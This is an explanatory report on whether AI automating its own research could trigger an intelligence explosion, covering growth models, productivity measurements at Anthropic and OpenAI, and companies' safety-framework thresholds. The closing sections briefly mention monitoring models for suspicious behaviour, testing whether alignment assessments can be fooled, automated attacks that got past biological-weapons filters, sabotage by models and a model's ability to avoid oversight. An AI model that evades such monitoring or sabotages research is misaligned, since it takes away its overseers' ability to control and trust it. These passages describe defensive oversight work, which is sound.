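Whether the feedback speeds up or dies out depends heavily on whether small experiments can predict what will work in a large model. If AI becomes better than people at making these predictions, it will need less compute for each discovery. But some improvements that help a large model a lot barely help a small one, so a small test could miss them.

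### Training time, chips and power

A better training method doesn't make AI researchers more capable until a company has trained a model with it. Long training runs therefore limit how often the feedback loop can repeat. Companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs, or improve an existing model's tools and later training without starting from scratch. Either would weaken the limit, but shorter runs would give up some of the capability a full-length run could produce.

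Chips and power are slower to increase because they require factories, power stations and data centres, so the simple model holds compute fixed. That assumption becomes too strict over several years. Genewein and colleagues cite annual growth of about 1.5 times in the compute a dollar buys and about 2.5 times in investment in computing hardware. If both trends continued for the 35 months of the fastest case above, compute would grow nearly fiftyfold. Greater output from AI could also pay for more hardware, adding a second feedback loop through the wider economy.

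But those trends may not last. Cunningham and colleagues warn that power, capital or the size of the economy could limit further growth in compute. A slowdown would matter a great deal, because algorithms have so far improved alongside rapidly growing compute.

### What past research suggests about returns

Nobody can yet observe a fully automated AI company, so researchers estimate the returns from past data. A common method, described in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. The result is called *r*. For example, if research inputs double every 12 months and efficiency doubles every 10, *r* is 1.2.

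In the growth model, *r* equals λ divided by β. If efficiency has grown at a steady rate, the extra research effort must have just made up for the increasing difficulty, and this happens only when the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort equals *r*. An *r* above 1 means that automated research would speed up, as long as nothing else holds it back.

In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, companies have needed more and more research to keep improving at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues report that two studies of software, by Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI and by Eth and Davidson at the research organisation Forethought, also found that progress would not accelerate without extra feedback. An explosion is still possible, because AI could provide the growing research effort that companies now have to hire. Whitfill and Wu report that Erdil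 and colleagues found an *r* above 1 possible, but that the evidence was imperfect and varied between areas of software.

Software progress on fixed compute may also be harder than past gains suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces 88% of the efficiency gains it reconstructs, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more as models get larger. One was the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If this is right, much of the gain that researchers credit to better algorithms would not have appeared without far more compute.

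Davidson accepts the objection but thinks its effect is small. He guesses that companies compare each new frontier model with the previous year's methods, and training compute grows only a few-fold in a year. In an example with invented numbers, last year's methods would need 3.3 times as much compute to match this year's model, which he rounds to 3. If the company tested the new methods at last year's scale instead, the gain would be a factor of 2.5.

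That correction matters little only if *r* is well above 1. Because *r* compares rates of growth, replacing a threefold gain with a 2.5-fold gain lowers it by about a sixth. An *r* of 1.2 would fall to 1.0, the boundary between speeding up and slowing down. Davidson's numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a rough estimate slightly above 1 is weak evidence that an explosion will happen.

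### The criticality condition

The growth model describes research that AI does alone. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences models research that people and AI may share. He defines the ratio R<sub>AI</sub> as χ*a*/σ. Here, *a* is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next system, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder.

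Suppose a gain could make later research 3% more productive, but half of that benefit is lost because code fails its tests or results wait for review. If progress also gets 2% harder, R<sub>AI</sub> is 0.5 × 3/2, or 0.75. Because this is below 1, the effect of the gain fades from one development cycle to the next, whereas it would grow if R<sub>AI</sub> were above 1.

When AI does all the research, with no lost benefit and no delay, R<sub>AI</sub> equals λ/β, which is also Davidson's *r*. But in Burtsev's model, R<sub>AI</sub> may rise as companies get better at using AI's work, then fall as good ideas within the current approach run out. A new approach could then start another period of self-amplifying progress.

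R<sub>AI</sub> can be above 1 while people are still involved, so a rule that applied only once AI worked entirely alone could come too late. A company that reviews AI's work quickly and uses the good results may pass on most of the benefit, while a fully autonomous system may pass on very little if its results often fail their tests.

The model also includes the delay before an improvement leads to better research. When research is very fast, the effect of a gain can grow by a factor of at most R<sub>AI</sub> per development cycle. If R<sub>AI</sub> is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect can grow by a factor of at most 2.25 in a year, however many AI researchers a company runs. The simple growth model doesn't have this limit, so doubling times can become as short as its equation allows.

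Burtsev illustrates the model with several scenarios that differ only in the strength of the feedback, *a*. He sets the scenario without feedback to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, 24 years from now, roughly in line with expert surveys. AGI here means broad competence across a set of important tasks.

| Strength of feedback (*a*) | R<sub>AI</sub> at the start | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
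|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The starting values of R<sub>AI</sub>, calculated from Burtsev's formula, show how much the most dramatic results depend on his assumptions. The two fastest scenarios both start above 1, so they assume that self-amplifying progress has already begun. Burtsev says that nobody has measured the main quantities and that the dates are not forecasts. In the slower scenarios, even weak feedback, with R<sub>AI</sub> far below 1, brings superintelligence about 22 years closer.

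The feedback can also speed up across an industry even if it would die out within each company alone. Suppose that each gain at one company leads to further gains worth 0.6 of the original there and 0.5 at a rival that learns from it, and that the rival's gains have the same effects in reverse. Each gain then leads to further gains worth 1.1 times the original in total, although both companies could truthfully report a ratio below 1. Measuring each company separately would miss this, and so would a model with a single *A*.

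### How fast efficiency is rising

In the worked example, efficiency at first doubles every six months, so it quadruples in a year. This is within the range of published estimates. Earlier studies found improvements of about threefold a year. According to Genewein and colleagues, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combined results from many different tests on one scale and estimated about sixfold a year, or a doubling about every four and a half months.

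MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, an improvement of 16 to 60 times a year between 2023 and 2025. It measures how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to match an earlier model's capabilities. Later developers can learn from the first company's methods and results, so the figure probably overstates how fast the frontier moves. The estimate also includes post-training, which the older threefold estimate mostly left out.

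Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, which is less than outsiders had typically guessed.

Reinforcement learning accounts for some of this progress. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet did about equally well at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. An estimate based only on pretraining would have missed nearly all of that improvement.

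Kaplan's statement weakens the argument that better software always needs much larger training runs. But compute can still limit progress, because a company can keep each run modest and still use a great deal of compute to test ideas. He also described compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His evidence shows that algorithms can improve quickly while research compute is plentiful, but in the simple model they must keep improving even when research compute is fixed.

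What people call algorithmic progress may also include improvements in training data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that these have mattered far more in recent years than most changes to the algorithms themselves. AI can help make such data, so better AI could still lead to better data and, in turn, to better AI. But this progress might slow if the best data continued to depend on human experts or slow real-world experiments.

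Different measures can give different answers about whether progress has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined how well OpenAI's models predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code. Since early 2026, the prediction error had been falling about seven times faster than before. Radar Digital notes that broader measures of capability did not speed up nearly as much. Estimating *r* from prediction error could therefore give a much higher answer than estimating it from general ability.

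### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues tried to combine these pieces into one test. They measured capability with an Epoch AI index and calculated that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating by itself. They estimated the actual gain per point at about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI helped engineers. In Burtsev's terms, that would put R<sub>AI</sub> at very roughly 0.6.

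The result fits the view that AI already speeds up research without yet setting off an explosion. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI's contribution was rising, so the latest value may be higher. It also relies on engineers' estimates of their own productivity, which could be too high or too low. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that evaluators who examined Anthropic that autumn saw no clear bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns. That is a reason not to assume that one of the brakes will take effect in time, although a bottleneck might become visible only when research moves faster.

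Better data from the companies would narrow the range considerably. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the laboratories, how research spending divides among people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Anthropic has begun to report how it allocates its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Davidson also asks companies to run a fairly cheap test, in which they would train a model with this year's methods on last year's amount of compute and publish how much better it is than last year's model.

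## Measuring how much AI research is already automated

Claude writes most of the new code at Anthropic, and in March 2026 the company's researchers estimated that it multiplied their output by about four. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reached that figure after its staff spent 11 weeks working at the company. These numbers could all be right, because code is only one part of research, and researchers' output is only one influence on how fast models improve. But each measure is also prone to its own errors, most of which make AI research look more automated than it is.

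### Code

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase. Before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have given a higher figure, 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be slightly low, because the company's records miss some of Claude's work and some of the remaining lines come from automatic tools. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites reports of 75% or more from OpenAI and Google.

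The share of code that Claude writes is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. Suppose an engineer writes her usual 100 lines in a day and has Claude write another 400 for a tool that nobody ends up using. Claude has written 80% of that day's code, but the research is no further along than it would have been without Claude.

Output per engineer has a similar weakness. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Many staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agreed.

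Some of the extra code is also for work that people would never have taken on. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have spent four years on them, so Claude did not save the company four years of work.

More code also needs more review, and Anthropic found that human review had become a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict. Claude now reads every proposed change before engineers merge it. In Anthropic's test on past changes, this automatic review caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website.

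### What researchers report

The fourfold estimate comes from a poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams. They estimated how much they produced with a model called Claude Mythos Preview compared with working without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so it should leave out extra work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the wording and METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

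In a METR experiment in early 2025, experienced programmers took about 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the same programmers might well be faster with AI today. The result still shows that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up.

In February 2026, METR (2026) concluded that a second, larger experiment, begun in August 2025, was giving unreliable results. More and more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If AI helped these developers most, the experiment would understate the gain from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up.

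Productivity estimates also depend on whether they measure speed or value. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. Someone who finishes three reports in the time one used to take has not tripled the value of their work if only the first mattered. Anthropic's poll asked about output, which may be closer to speed than to value.

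Another check on the fourfold gain is whether it fits the pace of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, so a true fourfold gain should nearly double it. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take a gain about ten times as large as the one it observed, or roughly fortyfold. The two estimates differ by a factor of eight, so even an accurate poll would leave the effect on overall progress uncertain.

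By November, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting about a twelvefold gain from the company's internal models. Cotra, who works at METR, noted that this was surprisingly close to her estimate that doubling progress would take about a tenfold gain. But her estimate depends on rough assumptions about how much research needs scarce compute, and the staff's figure has the same weaknesses as the earlier poll.

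### Tests with a fixed score

A computer scores the results of set tasks, so they don't depend on anyone's impressions. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

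The 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how wasteful the starting program is. Engineers have presumably removed much of the waste from the code that trains Claude, so the result doesn't mean that Claude could speed up Anthropic's real training runs by as much. The comparisons of Claude models with each other and with a person on the same task are more informative. They show that Claude has become far better than skilled people at one recurring part of research.

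METR tests a wider range of software work. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Length means the time a skilled person needs for the task, and the model may finish much sooner. To set these lengths, METR hired programmers and timed them, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. One task, speeding up a tool that tests trading methods on past data, took them about eight hours.

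Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes in March 2024. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. According to Anthropic, time horizons now double about every four months, down from every seven. If that continued, the 12-hour time horizon of early 2026 would grow to 96 hours, or twelve working days, a year later.

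Success half the time is a low standard for work that nobody checks, although the trend looks the same at 80% reliability. METR is also running out of tasks that are long enough. It found that Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Epoch AI says these tests leave out much of what makes research hard, such as coordinating five projects at once or working with a million lines of code and no clear criterion for success.

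A test called PostTrainBench comes closer to the work of building a frontier model. It gives an agent ten hours on a single chip to improve a model whose weights anyone can download. Clark reports in *Import AI 468* how quickly the scores have risen.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 23.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41.8% |
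| Claude Opus 5 with the Locus harness | 44.7% |
| Human baseline | 51.1% |

Locus, a harness built by the startup Intology, raised Claude Opus 5's score by more than ten points without changing the model. A low score may therefore reflect a poor harness instead of a weak model, so such tests can understate what AI can do. Scores also depend on compute. On a longer version of the test, Locus scored 51.6% and beat the human baseline, but it used more than 4,000 hours of chip time, over 400 times the standard allowance. Clark expected an AI system to beat the human baseline on the standard test before the end of 2026.

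### Research without a fixed score

In all these tests, people set the goal in advance and a program measures success, so an agent can try one change after another and keep whatever raises the score. Much research is harder to organise this way, because the researcher has to decide which ideas are worth testing and what evidence would settle the question.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two AI papers that had been submitted to a leading conference but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers asked each paper's original authors, who had already spent months on the same question, to grade the agent's work as conference reviewers would.

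Other researchers have sent AI-written papers through ordinary peer review, but acceptance is weak evidence of quality. When the same conference had two committees review the same papers, it found that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the ones that were accepted.

Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running models, further compute for experiments and full internet access. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. But the authors clearly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

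The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like the authors' own, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They sought feedback from AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers found many of the faults the authors later pointed out. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of redesigning the research. Both finished with more than half of their credit unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

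A poor harness doesn't seem to explain the failures. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the company's own harness, nearly all of the problems recurred.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Newer models have since appeared, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing within weeks of the study. Still, the results help explain why Anthropic's agents did so well on the problem of supervising a stronger model, since people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules for them.

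### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement more directly. It looked at sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing, and picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It showed various models only the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

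Mythos Preview beat the researcher 64% of the time, up from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model the previous November. These results don't show that Claude has better judgement overall than Anthropic's researchers, because the company deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly.

To check whether the judge simply favoured AI, Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, which suggests that it did not simply favour AI. But the result also means that the models seldom improved on good decisions, and might often have made them worse.

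How often a model would win overall depends on how often researchers make mistakes. If every decision resembled those in one set or the other, and a tenth of decisions were mistakes, the model would win 0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%, or about 24% of the time. It would win more than half the time only if researchers made mistakes in over two-thirds of their decisions.

The first set is still useful for comparing models, since they all faced the same moments. With only 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. A model like this could give a valuable second opinion, provided the researcher can tell when to take its advice. The results give little reason to think it could direct the research alone.

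### Work handed to agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, they had run for less time in total than people worked. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000.

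*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described this as more than three days of research output for every day that people worked. But OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, not what they achieved. An agent that spends all day on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as one that makes a discovery in the same time. Anthropic's ratio of six agent hours to each human hour doesn't show that Anthropic has automated more of its research than OpenAI, because the ratio covers the whole company and counts only interactive agents.

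The number of experiments is just as hard to interpret. In August, OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but the company's compute had also grown a lot.

Data on completed tasks are more useful. OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

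Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on its most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. It counts a session as a success only if Claude clearly completed the task without needing correction. The two companies sort tasks and define success differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Both also use AI to judge outcomes, and their success rates can change simply because staff start giving agents easier or harder work.

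A fall in interventions could mean that agents need less help, or that people are checking them less. *Comprehension Audits* points out that an intervention doesn't show that the researcher understood the code, since they may only have noticed that it failed.

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is compatible with the failures Kirgis and colleagues found, because the tasks in their study were not well defined. But OpenAI's definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may receive, so the claim would be hard for outsiders to test.

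OpenAI's next goal is to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which Kahn describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI says the system would work under human supervision, so building it would not necessarily amount to full recursive self-improvement.

### Rating the whole job

Companies tend to measure whatever is easiest to count. Epoch AI wrote its list of more than sixty tasks partly to show what such measures leave out. The American database of occupations was too vague for this, because its closest entry to an AI researcher includes tasks such as analysing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost everything the researcher does.

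Epoch AI's list divides the work into six categories:

- deciding what to work on and where to spend resources;
- designing research ideas and engineering plans;
- building code and datasets;
- running training, tests and computer systems;
- analysing experiments, models and outside research;
- communicating findings and decisions.

Each category has narrower groups of tasks. The running category, for example, covers watching training runs for problems, keeping large groups of computers working and providing a reliable service to customers. Epoch AI split up a task if AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. It also separated tasks that need research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

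OpenAI used these categories to sort the text its agents produced for researchers. The amount of text grew in every category between January and August 2026, with especially large increases in technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. But that share may understate AI's influence on planning, because a choice between two projects can take a paragraph, while the code for the chosen one runs to thousands of lines.

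Anthropic has rated its research and development on Epoch AI's automation scale. According to *Comprehension Audits*, in August 2026 Claude led 26% of this work (a rating of 4) and at least collaborated on more than 90% (a rating of 3 or higher). Anthropic's staff were therefore still closely directing Claude on about two-thirds of the work.

The 26% depends on how Anthropic weighs different tasks, so it doesn't mean that the company is about a quarter of the way to full RSI. A task that AI has made very quick will count for little if tasks are weighted by the hours people spend on them, but it could count for a lot if they are weighted by the amount of work produced.

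The remaining tasks may also be harder to automate than the first ones. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that progress continues at a similar rate on the work AI now does worst, including choosing research goals.

### How fast the models are improving

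METR looked at how fast Anthropic's models were improving rather than adding up these separate measures. It mainly used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

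The statistical margin of error runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times, but the choice of method affects the estimate even more. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from other companies lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

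The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz notes that the data from public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress. Adding Anthropic's newest internal models makes that explanation much less plausible and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before by METR's estimate, and more than 1.5 times as fast by Tadepalli's, which attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

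Progress has sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length. Claude was then writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. METR's comparison period starts at almost the same time, so the recent acceleration comes on top of the earlier one. But a new training method could have caused part of the recent acceleration, as one seems to have done in 2024.

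Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning about the causes because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

A small difference near the twofold mark can also seem more important than it is. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. These figures are too uncertain to show whether the true speed-up was above or below two.

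AI is very probably speeding up Anthropic's research, and a reasonable central estimate is that it doubles progress on well-defined tasks. The evidence is weaker for messy, open-ended work and for AI working alone, because most of it comes from tasks with clear answers and from AI helping people. According to Globaia, METR found that AI working alone could not yet add much to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". The figures on agent use at OpenAI can't provide a similar estimate, and the company expects overall progress to speed up less than agent use does.

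The most important missing measurement is how much AI speeds up research when compute stays the same. A company could randomly assign similar projects to teams using either its newest model or last year's, give them equal compute, and ask experts to judge the results without knowing which model each team had used. Comparing two models would avoid METR's difficulty in finding people willing to work without AI. The company would have to deliberately slow some of its projects, but if it repeated the experiment with each new model, it would learn whether AI's contribution to research was growing fast enough to sustain the feedback.

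## Setting the thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards

Anthropic has promised extra safeguards once AI doubles the pace of its progress, and METR estimated that this pace had nearly doubled. The promise is in Anthropic's safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to the safeguards they require. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have frameworks that cover AI research done by AI. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they had crossed one of their thresholds for such research, but neither threshold required the company to stop.

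### How a safety framework works

In 2023, METR proposed policies that set thresholds for triggering stronger safeguards, and Anthropic published the first that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve developers with such a policy.

The developer first describes a capability threshold, the level at which a capability would make a model dangerous, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. It then tests new models for signs of that capability. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must add safeguards or stop.

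AI research is an unusual capability to have on the list, because being good at it does no direct harm. The danger is that it may lead to stronger models too quickly. Transformer quotes OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, which warned that a "concentrated burst of capability gains could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react".

A threshold has to leave enough time to prepare, and faster progress shortens that time. Anthropic's first framework had a sixfold buffer, measured in effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). If effective compute grows ninefold a year, that buffer lasts about ten months. If progress doubles in speed, each year brings two years' growth, or 81-fold, and the buffer lasts about five months. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large one should be.

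### The thresholds for AI research

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical, which the company was still using to rate models in November 2026. A model reaches High if its effect is "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research and development. OpenAI would accept as evidence either a "superhuman" AI research scientist or a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. An example would be making an improvement equivalent to the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in four weeks.

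Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold, which the company can reach in two ways. Its models might become good enough to replace its "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. Or Anthropic might "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the previous rate. The new rate must be twice both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. This wording took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

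Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets what the company calls critical capability levels. The September 2025 version has two for research on improving AI. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI" for about the same total cost. The April 2026 version still has critical levels for this research.

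| Threshold | What the developer measures | Baseline | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | How much the model helps each researcher | Their work in 2024 | Adequate safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Full automation, shown by a superhuman AI researcher or a sustained fivefold pace | Progress in 2024 | Adequate safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
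| Anthropic, substitution | Whether models could replace all research staff | Up to five times the cost of the staff | A list of planned safeguards, with delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Doubled progress, observed or expected, plausibly due in large part to automation | The pace without much help from AI | The same as for substitution |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration (2025 wording) | Whether using the model has substantially sped up AI progress | Historical rates | A review of the safety case before release and, at advanced levels, before large internal deployments |
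| Google DeepMind, automation (2025 wording) | Whether the model could do all the work of any AI research team at Google | About the same total cost | The same as for acceleration |

OpenAI's High level is the easiest to reach early, since an assistant can be very useful long before it changes the pace of a whole company. But reaching it gives little evidence of whether the feedback is getting stronger. A rule based on pace is closer to the danger, but it requires data that only the company has, and the acceleration may show up late.

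### What Anthropic must do past its threshold

At this threshold, Anthropic plans to:

- complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models;
- assess its models' alignment systematically, and test whether those assessments can be fooled;
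- find ways around its own safeguards more effectively than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- report on all of this publicly, with at least one independent reviewer.

According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic met one of its goals, for testing its safeguards, on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. An automated system had been better at getting past Anthropic's biological weapons filters than the company's bug bounties, which pay outsiders for successful attacks.

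Anthropic recommends much stricter conditions for the whole industry. A developer past this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that even a leading state could not steal and misuse its models. It should also be able to show that no insider, including the chief executive, could misuse them, and that the models were unlikely to have acquired dangerous goals in training. But Anthropic writes of these conditions that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

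Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will wait as long as necessary to make a strong case for safety, provided it still believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Companies rarely know this much about their rivals' unreleased models, so in most circumstances neither commitment would apply. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

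### What changed after 2025, and why

The largest change to any of the frameworks was to Anthropic's obligations, in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks every developer should do.

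Anthropic reasons that total risk depends on several companies. If one stopped while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. The argument has some merit, but every developer can make it, and a threshold does not slow development if no developer will act on it alone.

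In March 2025, Anthropic had two thresholds for AI research, one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically speeding up progress. Its 2026 policy has no separate threshold for entry-level work, although Anthropic concedes that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured ones.

Anthropic revised how it would recognise the remaining threshold in April and again in July. In July it decided not to count cases where AI only makes up for a slowdown. Suppose ideas have become so hard to find that the rate of progress would halve without AI, and AI brings it back to last year's rate. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic excluded such cases because the trend might continue steadily instead of accelerating.

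That makes sense for a threshold meant to detect the start of an intelligence explosion. But a company in this position would depend heavily on AI for its research, and its staff might already be approving work they had not read. Anthropic addresses that danger with a separate threshold, which applies at any pace of progress to widely used models that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic effects later.

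Google DeepMind has started checking for risks earlier. It already reviewed safety cases, structured arguments that a model's risks are acceptably low, before releasing models that had reached a critical level. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) extended this to large internal deployments of models with advanced research abilities, because these can be risky even if the model is never released. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some areas to catch potential risks sooner. One covers stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to avoid oversight and understand its own circumstances. The same revision combined AI research and misalignment into one category, which makes sense because a misaligned model does the most damage when it helps build its successor.

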